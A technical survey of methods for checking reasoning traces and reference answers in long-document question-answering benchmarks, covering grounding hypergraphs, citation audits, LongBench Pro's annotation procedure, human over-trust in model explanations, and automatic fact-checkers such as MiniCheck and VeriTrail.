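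### Tracing statements back

A reasoning trace can contain a jump early on and no errors after it. To find out which later steps depend on the jump, a checker needs a map of which steps depend on which. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to draw this map automatically.

A language model examines small sets of earlier statements and judges how each set bears on a later statement. It can label the relation as entailment, as a weaker kind of support called "implied", as neutral or as contradiction. After some pruning, the first two labels become links. The result is a *hypergraph*, a network in which one link can lead from several statements together to another. A program then decides for each statement *t* whether it is grounded, written G(*t*) = 1, or not:

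G(*t*) = 1 if *t* is the given context; otherwise G(*t*) = max over linked sets *P* of (min over *s* in *P* of G(*s*))

The maximum means one good set of premises is enough, though the minimum requires every premise in that set to be grounded too. A statement is "supported" if some chain of links leads all the way back to the context, "unsupported" if it has links but none leads all the way back, and an "orphan" if it has no usable links. Contradicted statements also fail.

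The result for the ferry trace depends on the context. If the context is only the question, T1 is an orphan because nothing before it gives Mara's arrival time, and T2 and T3 also fail. If the context is the whole source text, T1 still fails because of the suitcase, but T2 passes. The program accepts T2 because S1, S2 and S3 together support it, even though the trace never mentions the closing time.

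A builder could use this difference to sort the faults. The first run would include only the source facts that the trace has stated, and the second would include the full text. A step that fails only the first run is a jump, and a step that fails both is an unsupported inference. This is a proposal that Kohli and colleagues did not test. It would also need a stricter rule for links. Their "implied" label covers plausible explanations, which suits medical diagnosis. But "she crossed without a ticket" is a plausible explanation of a coat in a cabin, so T3 might pass.

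They tested the method on Olympiad mathematics and on 40 real cases from paediatric urology. For each case, a small model recommended the next clinical step and gave its reasons, and two physicians labelled the resulting 305 statements. Some of the results for urology are:

| Checker | Sound statements accepted | Faulty statements flagged | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 95.0% | 20.7% | 15.7 |
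| GPT-OSS-120B with the hypergraph | 52.5% | 64.1% | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked directly | 81.9% | 43.4% | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 90.0% | 40.7% | 30.7 |

Kohli and colleagues summarise the first two columns by their harmonic mean, which rises from 0.34 to 0.58 when GPT-OSS-120B works with the hypergraph, and they conclude that the method is more reliable than direct judging. But the hypergraph adds less than one point in the last column, where a checker that accepted statements at random would score about 0, whatever share it accepted. The hypergraph mostly made the model reject more statements, both sound and faulty. The two direct judges at the bottom of the table were better at telling sound statements from faulty ones. In mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B had a higher harmonic mean without the hypergraph (0.68 against 0.63).

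The labels may explain part of this weak showing. The physicians judged whether a statement was clinically correct, whereas the program checked whether the rest of the trace supported it, and a correct statement can lack support. The method also doesn't check facts outside the trace, as Kohli and colleagues point out, so a false statement can count as supported if it follows coherently from a false premise. On this evidence, the hypergraph is more useful for finding the steps that a known fault affects than for finding the fault.

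### A citation for every step

Jumps are easier to see when the drafting model has to cite evidence for each step. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) requires this in an appendix on auditing traces. Each step consists of a claim, the passages it cites and, optionally, a degree of confidence. A separate model estimates the probability that the claim is supported, then estimates it again after a program blanks out the cited passages.

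Write *p*₁ for the probability with the evidence, *p*₀ for the probability without it, and τ for the required level, which was 0.75 in the main test. A step passes if

KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₀) ≥ KL(τ ‖ *p*₀), where KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

KL measures how far one probability lies from another. When *p*₀ is below 0.75 and the evidence raises the probability, the formula requires *p*₁ to reach 0.75. The blanking makes a difference when the model would accept the claim even without the evidence. With *p*₀ = 0.90 and *p*₁ = 0.92, the left side is about 0.002 and the right side about 0.092, so the step fails even though the model assigns a probability of 0.92 that it is supported. This is a sensible guard against claims that a checking model accepts from memory.

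T1 would fail this test if it cited S3, because S3 doesn't mention a suitcase. T2 would fail if it cited only S3, but should pass if it also cited S1 and S2, which supply the missing premises. T3 would fail whatever it cited. Requiring a citation for every step can therefore repair some jumps before anyone checks the trace.

Karim and colleagues tried the audit on QuALITY, an existing set of reading-comprehension questions. In the basic version, 21 percent of 369 traces passed. The answers were right in 83 percent of the traces that passed and 62 percent of those that failed. The model's average probability without evidence was about 4 percent, so the blanking probably decided few cases, and most of the difference came from whether the cited passages supported the claims.

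### Correct answers with faulty traces

The ferry item has a sound answer and a trace with three faults, and a builder has to decide whether to discard it, repair it or keep it as it is. Such cases are common. In DocScope, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues in which no system gave complete evidence for more than 29 percent of its correct answers, the detailed results show what was missing:

| Evidence given with a correct answer | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
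|---|---|---|
| Pages, regions and facts complete | 29.1% | 22.6% |
| Pages and facts complete, regions not | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| Pages and regions complete, facts not | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| Only pages complete | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Nothing complete | 19.0% | 14.2% |

Marking the exact region of a page matters little for a written trace. Without that requirement, the share of correct answers with complete evidence rises to 57 percent for GPT-5.4 and 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest of the 18 models. More than a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct answers still lacked a page or a fact. These gaps are mostly repairable, because human annotators had marked the necessary evidence in the documents. *RealCompanion*, the benchmark built on real conversations, also shows a gap between faulty reasons and faulty replies.

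The case for discarding is that a faulty trace suggests the answer may be wrong. The QuALITY figures imply that discarding every trace that failed the audit would have removed about 112 of the 125 wrong answers, but also about 179 of the 244 right ones. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger drafting model would make fewer mistakes, but discarding its faulty traces would still remove right answers along with wrong ones. A builder may accept this trade-off when new drafts are easy to generate, and LongBench Pro has a rule to discard traces with jumps.

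If the builder discards every item with a jump, the benchmark will shift towards short chains of reasoning, because the drafting model has more chances to skip a fact when a question combines six than when it combines two. This matters because long chains are usually the reason for using long documents.

If only the question and the reference answer go into the benchmark, the builder should respond to a faulty trace by deriving the answer again from the source text. If the two answers match, the builder can keep the item and discard the trace. Keeping the item without this check would be careless, because the flagged answers in QuALITY were wrong much more often than the others.

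The trace needs repair if the builder will publish it or train a model on it. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 faulty examples, taken from items without a complete evidence path, to their checking model's training data, the average accuracy of the systems it supervised fell from 85.6 to 83.0 percent. Their model checks steps, and the effect on a model that learns to write them could be larger or smaller.

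To repair a jump, the checker finds a passage that contains the missing premise, adds the premise as a step with its own citation, and rechecks every later step that depends on it. If no such passage exists, the checker deletes the step and checks whether the answer is still supported. The ferry answer is still supported without the suitcase and T3. The answer about Bacall's spouse depends on the marriage, so the builder has to add a passage that mentions it, ask about Bogart by name, or drop the item.

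Having a model repair its own trace is risky because it may justify the step instead of testing it. Kwon and colleagues describe a question about the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city. The passages identify the city as Tucson and give the figure 7,531. When the model checked its own work, it switched to Phoenix, found no figure for it in the passages, wrote that it should consult external sources, and answered 10,611.

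*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes this harder. One model first lists the facts, assumptions and constraints in the problem without seeing the trace, so it cannot invent a premise to justify a bad step. Another model then rewrites the trace in a formal notation that states each step's premises. A program checks that each premise is on the list or comes from an earlier step, and it does the calculations. A model judges the inferences that the program cannot, and faulty steps go back to the writer with a description of the error. T2 would have to declare the closing time as a premise, and the program could then compare 17:30 with 17:00. T3's premises could all pass the program's check, so the model would still have to judge T3. Zhong and colleagues tested the design on competition mathematics, robot planning and kinship puzzles. Listing every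 relevant fact in advance would be a much larger task for a 300-page report.

### The trace as an argument

Even when every step of a trace is sound, the reference answer may not follow from the last step. Karim and colleagues asked a model how many r's are in "strawberry" and had it keep a running count. In a long trace, the count was correct throughout, but the model's final answer was 6. A checker should therefore compare the last step of a trace with the reference answer as well as with the steps before it.

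The example also shows that a written trace can differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model may reach an answer first and write the steps afterwards. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot rule this out, since a trace may be a rationalisation even when every claim in it has good evidence.

This limitation is serious for someone who wants to know how the model works, but it matters much less to a benchmark builder, who needs to know whether the source text supports the answer. The five-step version of the ferry trace shows that it does support the answer, and a reader can confirm this from S1, S2 and S3 without knowing where the steps came from. Mathematicians likewise consider a proof valid if its steps follow, even if its author guessed the theorem before finding the argument.

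The origin of a trace does affect how a checker should read it. A model that starts from an answer and looks for support tends to cite the passages that favour the answer and leave out the ones that don't. If the ferry text also stated that the office had stayed open late that Sunday, the five-step trace could be wrong even though its three citations were accurate. The checker therefore also has to search the source text for passages that the trace doesn't cite.

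## Human checking with the model's solution as a guide

A trace saves a checker time only if the checker uses it to guide their reading. LongBench Pro (Chen et al., January 2026) organised the whole check around the model's written explanations.

### The procedure in LongBench Pro

The benchmark has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, with source texts of roughly 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each document, annotators prompted five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Each model drafted three items and had to check its own work before replying. The annotators then went through the candidates in this order:

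1. They read the design rationale and decided whether the question fitted the task, relied only on the document and avoided subjective judgement.
2. They compared the answer and the steps of the trace with the document.
3. They put the question to all five models. If every model answered correctly, they discarded the item unless it was especially valuable.
4. They kept the best remaining candidate, meaning the one that fitted the task most closely and was hardest. If none remained, they moved on to another document.
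5. They submitted the item to an expert, who approved it or sent it back for revision.

In the first two steps, an annotator could accept a candidate, repair it with minor edits or discard it. The guidelines call for discarding a candidate if "the reasoning contains hallucinations/jumps", but allow repair when a small change is enough. They also include the rules "Do not treat model hallucinations as facts" and "Do not generate unverifiable answers". Annotators may use the trace as an aid, but they must make the final judgement themselves.

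The ferry item would probably pass the second step. An annotator could delete the suitcase and T3, insert the closing time before T2, and leave the question and answer unchanged. But another annotator might reasonably consider three changes to a three-step trace more than minor and discard the item. Even if the item were kept, it would fail the third step, because all five models would surely answer "no".

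Of the 63 people who worked on the benchmark, 12 were experts with at least a year's experience and two months of special training. Everyone earned 50 yuan an hour. Reviewers for LongBench v2 earned 25 yuan per item, which gives a checker more reason to hurry than an hourly wage does.

### Looking for what the answer leaves out

Chen and colleagues reviewed every answer again, mainly because many of the answers are lists, such as all the misspelt words in a document or all the clauses where two contracts conflict. In their experience, people are good at judging whether an entry belongs on the list, while models are better at suggesting entries.

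Two annotators worked independently on each item. They checked every component of the stored answer against the document, then read five models' answers to the same question and looked for correct components that the stored answer lacked. If either annotator had any doubt, an expert decided whether the document was incomplete, the question unclear or the answer at fault.

An incomplete reference answer can penalise the best system. Suppose two contracts conflict in four clauses and the reference answer lists three of them. A system that finds all four has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.86. A system that misses the same clause as the reference answer scores 1. A checker who tests only the listed clauses will find nothing wrong, because the contracts support all three. The trace doesn't help either, because it explains how the drafting model found those three. Other models'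 answers can reveal the missing clause, unless all of them missed it too.

### People, models or both

To test the procedure, Chen and colleagues built items from 50 documents in three ways. Three experts then scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five qualities: fit to the task, reliance on the intended amount of text, difficulty, naturalness and correctness of the answer. Their agreement was 0.76.

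| Who built the items | Mean quality |
|---|---|
| People with models | 0.961 ± 0.042 |
| People alone | 0.948 ± 0.045 |
| Models alone | 0.896 ± 0.054 |

The gap between the top two rows is about 0.0125. If each row covers 50 items and the ± figures are standard deviations, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.005 to 0.030, so the gap could be due to chance. Changing three of the 50 answers from completely wrong to completely right would produce a gap of that size. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that people who check model drafts do about as well as people who write items themselves, but not that they do better.

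Models alone did clearly worse overall, though partly because nobody had removed their easy questions. On answer correctness, people alone came last because they left out components. Models alone did somewhat better, though they sometimes invented content, and people with models did best. This is probably the most useful result for someone building a benchmark, because people and models can correct each other's typical errors.

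The overall score is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the reference answers because an error in one can raise the item's difficulty score, which depends on how many of five models match the reference answer. If the ferry item has the correct reference answer, "no", all five models match it, and the item gets 0 for difficulty and 1 for correctness. If the reference answer is wrongly "yes", none match, and the item gets 1 for difficulty and 0 for correctness. With full marks on the other three qualities, the item averages 0.8 either way.

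The case for the procedure rests more on the time it saves. Models alone needed little time at any document length, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the time for people alone as growing exponentially with length. That may overstate the growth, because the benchmark's document lengths double from one group to the next (8,000 tokens, 16,000 and so on), so a time proportional to length would also double at each step. Either way, the procedure saves the most time on the longest documents, which take people the longest to check.

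### How a preference for hard items favours wrong answers

The rule that at least one model must fail has the unwanted side effect of treating hard questions and wrong reference answers alike, because a model can "fail" an item for either reason.

In this invented example, models draft 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. For 60 percent of the sound items, all five test models answer correctly, and those items are removed. All five match a wrong reference answer only when they share the drafter's mistake, say on 10 percent of the items with wrong reference answers.

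| | Right answer stored | Wrong answer stored | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| At least one model fails | 380 | 45 | 10.6% |

The rule more than doubles the share of wrong answers without creating a single one. In general, with *k* for the proportion of items that the rule keeps,

odds of a wrong answer after selection = odds before × (*k* for wrong answers / *k* for right answers)

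Here the odds that an item is wrong rise from 50/950 to 50/950 × 0.9/0.4, or about 0.12. Better test models strengthen the effect because they fail on fewer sound items. If all five models were right on the same 95 percent of the sound items, about 48 sound items would remain beside the 45 wrong ones. A builder who repeats the procedure with stronger models than those of 2025 should therefore check the surviving items more carefully. Choosing the hardest candidate in the fourth step adds to the problem, because a wrong item that no model "solves" looks harder than a sound item that one model gets wrong.

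The review steps reduce this effect but don't remove it. The annotators check the answer before they test the item's difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they catch 40 of the 50 wrong answers and keep all the sound items. The share of wrong answers is then 1.0 percent before the difficulty test and 2.3 percent after it, when nine remain. If the expert and the two later reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each of these, about one would be left.

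However, it is optimistic to assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, because whatever led one careful reader to accept the nine wrong answers may also mislead the next. If the later reviewers caught none of them, the share of wrong answers would stay at 2.3 percent. Chen and colleagues audited 300 finished items and found that 2.7 percent of the answers were not fully correct, but this figure doesn't show how many of those errors the difficulty rule had favoured.

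The models' answers in the later review are a better safeguard than another reading of the same trace. An annotator who sees five models answer "no" to the ferry question, against a stored "yes", has a strong reason to reread S2. Chen and colleagues use these answers mainly to find missing components. A builder could also use them to prioritize review, starting with items on which the models agree with each other but not with the reference answer. Five different wrong answers more likely mean that the question is hard or unclear. A person still has to read the passage, because five models can misread it in the same way.

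Lv and colleagues' training filter has the opposite bias because it discards items that models usually fail. In LongBench Pro, any remaining wrong benchmark answers should be most common in the "Extreme" group, the items that at most one of five strong models answers correctly. A low score on that group is therefore weaker evidence of poor reading than a low score on the easier groups.

### Whether a trace helps or misleads its reader

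How much a second reader helps also depends on how strongly the trace influences both readers. A trace can help them find S2 and S3 quickly, but it can also keep both from looking for a contrary passage.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how different aids affect people who check a model's answers. They recruited 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers about three popular-science articles on threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were plausible but incorrect versions that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could read the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw only a model's explanation of the answer.

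| What the group saw | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 98% | 60% |

The acceptance figures are estimates calculated from the published rates of accuracy and overall acceptance. The groups differed much less in overall accuracy, which was 86, 83 and 81 percent, a spread that could be chance. Most answers were right, so the explanation group could accept nearly everything and still be right most of the time.

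For a benchmark builder, accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a sound one. If the same rates held for 1,000 drafts with 50 wrong answers, people who saw only explanations would accept about 30 of the wrong answers and reject fewer than 20 sound items. People who saw paragraphs would accept about 10 wrong answers and reject about 150 sound items. Catching the additional wrong answers is usually worth the extra rejections, because drafts are easy to replace.

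The experiment probably overstates the danger for LongBench Pro's annotators, who had the document as well as the trace, whereas the explanation group could not open the article. This group also had some reason to trust the explanation, because Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. However, the harm was concentrated in answers that listed or summarised several points, not in simple facts such as where a study took place. Builders of long-document benchmarks mostly want the harder kind of answer.

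Two other experiments suggest that explanations are safer when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open two evidence passages for each claim. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and 64 percent of the participants opened both passages every time. Checkers may be less diligent with a 300-page report, which is much harder to consult than two short passages.

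Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no evidence to consult. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with a model's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants:

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
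|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read arguments on both sides. These results are more favourable to full traces than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. Even so, people who read the full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements,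 so a difference of seven points could be chance.

The same experiment also gives checkers reason to be wary of a trace that reads well. Participants accepted 87 percent of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 percent when they called it unhelpful, but they judged correctly less often when they called it helpful (56 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent).

The studies are consistent with Fok and Weld's view, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. A trace with exact citations does help readers verify it, since they can open S2 and look up the closing time, but it helps only with the passages it cites.

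To find contrary passages, an annotator can decide what would settle the question before reading the trace. For the ferry item, that would be the office's hours on that Sunday, so the annotator would search the whole document for the office and the date. A builder could also have another model write the best case against the stored answer, with quotations from the document. If the text contained a sentence about late opening that evening, the opposing case should include it. This adapts the two-sided explanations of Palod and colleagues to a setting where the reader, unlike their participants, can check the quotations.

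### Whether judging a critique is easier than judging an answer

The expert who reviews an annotator's verdict may have an easier task than the annotator. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They argue that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and that checking a critique of that solution may be easier still, because the critic has already picked out the steps that matter.

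Thirty-two graduates took part, most of them professional annotators. At the first level, they answered multiple-choice questions themselves. At the next, a participant read two other people's solutions, wrote a critique and chose an answer. One level higher, a participant read two such critiques along with the solutions and chose again. There were 64 questions in each subject, including two sets on reading comprehension, from a Chinese university test of English (CET-6) and from the Chinese section of the national college entrance examination:

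| | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: accuracy | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| English: vote with similar total effort | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| English: minutes | 18.4 | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| Chinese: accuracy | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Chinese: vote with similar total effort | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Chinese: minutes | 17.8 | 13.9 | 10.3 |

Accuracy rose and time fell at each level. But a person who judges two critiques can draw on four other people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared the levels with majority votes that took about the same total effort. Most of the highest level's advantage disappeared in that comparison. In both subjects, a vote among people who had judged answers scored within a fraction of one question of a person who had judged critiques. In English, a further level reached 67.2 percent, compared with 63.3 percent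 for a vote among critics, a difference of two or three questions.

The time saving is clearer, especially in Chinese, where judging critiques took about 40 percent less time than answering. This supports expert review as a quick additional check, but it gives little reason to expect the expert to be more accurate than a few ordinary annotators who check the answer separately and vote.

The results were less steady when people judged a model's work. On reading questions from a test for students of English, the participants alone answered only 34.4 percent correctly. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, both long since surpassed:

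| What people judged | 7B: model | 7B: people | 72B: model | 72B: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 52.3% | 59.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| Critiques | 61.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Critiques of critiques | 64.8% | 64.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

People improved on the work they were given in four of the six cases, by up to seven points, and did slightly worse in the other two. One question is worth 1.6 points, so several of these differences amount to a single question. Encouragingly, people who could answer barely a third of the questions correctly alone could often improve the work of a model that answered more than half correctly. When models critiqued their own answers and then their own critiques, they mostly failed to improve on their first answers.

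Unlike LongBench Pro's design, this one gave each participant two solutions or two critiques. That may matter, because participants could see where the two disagreed and look there, while an expert who receives one trace with one verdict has nothing to compare it with. A benchmark builder could give experts traces from two different models, preferably ones that reached different answers. Chen and colleagues propose critiques of critiques as their next step, to divide a check into parts that people can manage.

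### LiteraryQA and the correction of older items

A model can also check items that people wrote. NarrativeQA, a 2018 benchmark, contains questions about whole books and film scripts, but people wrote them from summaries. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) set out in *LiteraryQA* to repair the prose fiction part of NarrativeQA's test set.

Bonomo and colleagues first checked the documents. Of 177 books, eight came with a summary that did not match the text, which made 320 questions unanswerable from the source. Checking individual answers more carefully would not have fixed these questions, so it is worth confirming first that the document is the right one. After also removing plays and non-narrative works, they had 138 books and 4,223 items left.

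Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then compared each question and answer with the summary and rewrote those it found unacceptable. One question asked why a new *ship* came from Liverpool, although the summary mentions a new *crew*. Another asked how a character chose to travel, and one of its two stored answers was "All of the undergraduate students." The model changed 38 percent of the items, but many changes only fixed the grammar or paraphrased an acceptable answer, so this figure does not measure how many items had serious faults.

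Two of the authors checked a sample of 583 items from 20 books, which took each of them about 30 hours, or three minutes an item. They agreed fairly well on which original questions and answers were acceptable. The text gives an average kappa of 0.83, but the separate values in the results average 0.71. They then judged the corrections in the 176 items that the model had changed:

| What the model changed | Corrections judged right |
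|---|---|
| Only the question | 95–96% |
| Only the answers | 96% |
| Both | 65% |

Bonomo and colleagues therefore dropped all 308 items in which the model had changed both the question and an answer. The final test set has 3,785 items. If 4 to 5 percent of the remaining corrections are wrong, the model introduced or left a fault in roughly 50 to 80 of them, or about 2 percent of the set. This estimate excludes any faulty items that the model failed to flag.

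The checkers needed only three minutes an item because they used summaries, which typically have fewer than 500 words, instead of books that average 74,000 tokens. The method's main weakness is that a summary may simplify the plot or get a detail wrong, while the tested systems read the book itself. A checker who compares an answer only with the summary will approve one that repeats the summary's mistake. A benchmark builder could reduce this risk with little extra work by using the summary to find the relevant chapter and then checking the answer there.

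The poor record of double corrections also matters for LongBench Pro's minor edits. Rewriting a question can make the old answer wrong, and if the annotator then changes the answer too, the result is a new item that the trace no longer explains. That item should go back to the first step of the check, with a new trace.

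## Automatic checkers and their independence from the writer

Every change to an item requires another check, and having people go back to a 300-page report each time is slow and expensive. Benchmark builders therefore use programs for some of the checking. An automatic checker takes a passage and a claim and returns a verdict, often within seconds. How useful that verdict is depends on how often the checker is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the item.

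### How automatic checkers reach a verdict

The simplest automatic checker is an *entailment classifier*. Its developers train a small language model on pairs of texts labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For a new passage and claim, the classifier computes a probability for each label. Given the ferry text and the claim that Mara could no longer buy a ticket, it might return 0.85 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. The builder accepts claims whose entailment probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. A higher threshold rejects more faulty claims but also more sound ones.

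*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model trained specifically to check facts. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, following a fixed procedure for producing claims with realistic errors. The small model learned from these examples to check each fact in a claim and to recognise support spread over several sentences. The best version had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Like a classifier, it outputs a verdict without an explanation.

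A builder can also give a large general-purpose model the passage, the claim and instructions, and ask it to reason in writing before it decides. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had its judges return a short reason and the exact words that lacked support, which a person can then check.

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, uses a panel of judges to test whether models' long answers keep to a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A judge accepts an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the original version, which had three judges. The second version has two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge's score for a tested model is the percentage of answers it accepts, and the panel's score is the average of the two. Because the panel doesn't vote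 on individual answers, a builder who wants a verdict on each item has to add a rule, such as rejecting an item if either judge rejects it.

### How accurate they are

The usual test set is LLM-AggreFact, the collection of labelled claims whose reasoning demands Rao and Callison-Burch studied. Its leaderboard now has eleven parts and reports balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

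balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50 percent, however rare the faults are. *HalluGuard* reports 75.9 percent for GPT-4o as a prompted judge and 73.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page reports 77.4 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. *GauntletScore*, a checking system from November 2026, reaches 79.5 percent. Its two readers average about 78 and 77 percent alone, so combining them adds roughly two points.

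These averages hide large differences between the parts. *GauntletScore* reports 90.6 percent on claims from REVEAL, the collection of reasoning steps by Jacovi and colleagues, but only 60.0 percent on ExpertQA. GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B and both of GauntletScore's readers also score between 57 and 61 percent on ExpertQA. Since such different checkers all do only slightly better than chance, the claims may be very hard, or the people who labelled them may have used a different standard of support. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 6.6 percent of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a related set were mislabelled and another 9.1 percent were ambiguous, so even a perfect checker would score below 100 percent.

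A single average also doesn't tell a builder which kind of mistake to expect. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers. From the rates they published, one can work out that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not:

| Judge and prompt | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Plain accuracy |
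|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

The judge with the highest plain accuracy missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues sensibly used macro-F1 instead, and chose the two judges at the bottom of the table. The prompt mattered as much as the model. With a prompt they describe as only slightly modified, GPT-5 caught more than twice as many ungrounded answers but raised almost four times as many false alarms. A builder should therefore test the exact prompt that the checker will use, because a figure for GPT-5 is of little use without the prompt that produced it.

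Misses and false alarms partly cancel when a leaderboard only counts accepted answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged 77 of the 320 answers, yet it accepted 77 percent of them, close to the human raters' 79 percent. Such errors may be tolerable for ranking models, but a benchmark builder has to decide about each item.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

Suppose a builder has 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and GPT-5 performs as it did with the new prompt. It would catch about 68 faulty drafts, miss 32 and flag 246 sound ones. If the builder discarded everything it flagged, 686 drafts would remain, 4.7 percent of them faulty. If a person instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged draft, the review would take about 52 hours and save most of the sound ones.

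An error the checker misses stays in the benchmark, whereas a false alarm wastes only a few minutes or one replaceable draft. But checkers have more trouble with claims whose support is scattered across the document, so a builder who discards every flagged item will lose many of the questions that require reading across it.

### Why long documents are hard to check

Small checkers can take only a limited amount of text, so programs cut long documents into pieces. AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter entailment classifier, uses pieces of about 350 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck uses about 32,000. The program computes the probability that each piece entails the claim, then averages the few highest probabilities. For whole books, AlignScore worked best when the program used only the highest one.

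This fails when no piece contains all the premises. If S1, S2 and S3 were a hundred pages apart, the ferry's Sunday departure, the office's closing time and Mara's arrival time would be in three different pieces. No piece alone would entail that she was too late, so each would get a low probability, and averaging those probabilities wouldn't combine the premises.

Cuts can also separate a sentence from the words that explain it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a financial report in which clothing sales in one region fell by "high-single digits". The region's name, North America, was in a heading several lines above. Their checker found the sentence but missed the heading, so it rejected a correct claim about North America.

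Checking a claim that something never happens requires the whole document. For example, no single page entails that nobody ever asks Mara for her ticket, so a checker that looks for one supporting passage will reject the claim even if it is true. The checker should instead search every page for a counterexample, which here is a scene where someone does ask. But if it wrongly reports a counterexample on 1 page in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 300 pages is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A person would then have to read the reported pages, though that still takes far less time than reading the book.

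Giving a model the entire document avoids cutting the text, but the model may overlook one relevant sentence among thousands. Metropolitansky and Larson gave whole novels to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and the two models caught only 31 and 18 percent of the unsupported claims. Newer models have long surpassed both, so these rates probably understate how many such claims a model can catch today.

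### VeriTrail

Many systems process a long document in stages. They summarise each piece, then groups of summaries, and write the final text from the last summaries. A false statement can enter at any stage. *VeriTrail*, the checker that Metropolitansky and Larson built, uses the saved intermediate texts to follow a claim back to the source:

1. It splits the claim into parts to guide the search.
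2. It takes the texts from which the model directly wrote the final answer and numbers their sentences. A model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or a part of it, is true or false. The program discards numbers that don't exist, so no invented quotation can enter the evidence.
3. A model labels the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
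4. The program moves one stage closer to the source. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it goes back through all the texts it has just checked, in case the search missed something.
5. It stops when it has checked the relevant source text, when it runs out of evidence to follow, or after *q* consecutive verdicts of "not fully supported".

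Suppose a drafting model first summarised the ferry text as "Mara missed the ticket office but crossed anyway" and then answered from the summary that she crossed. VeriTrail would find that the summary supports the answer, but that S1 to S4 do not support the summary's claim that she crossed. It would therefore report that the error began in the summary, and the builder could check other items based on that summary.

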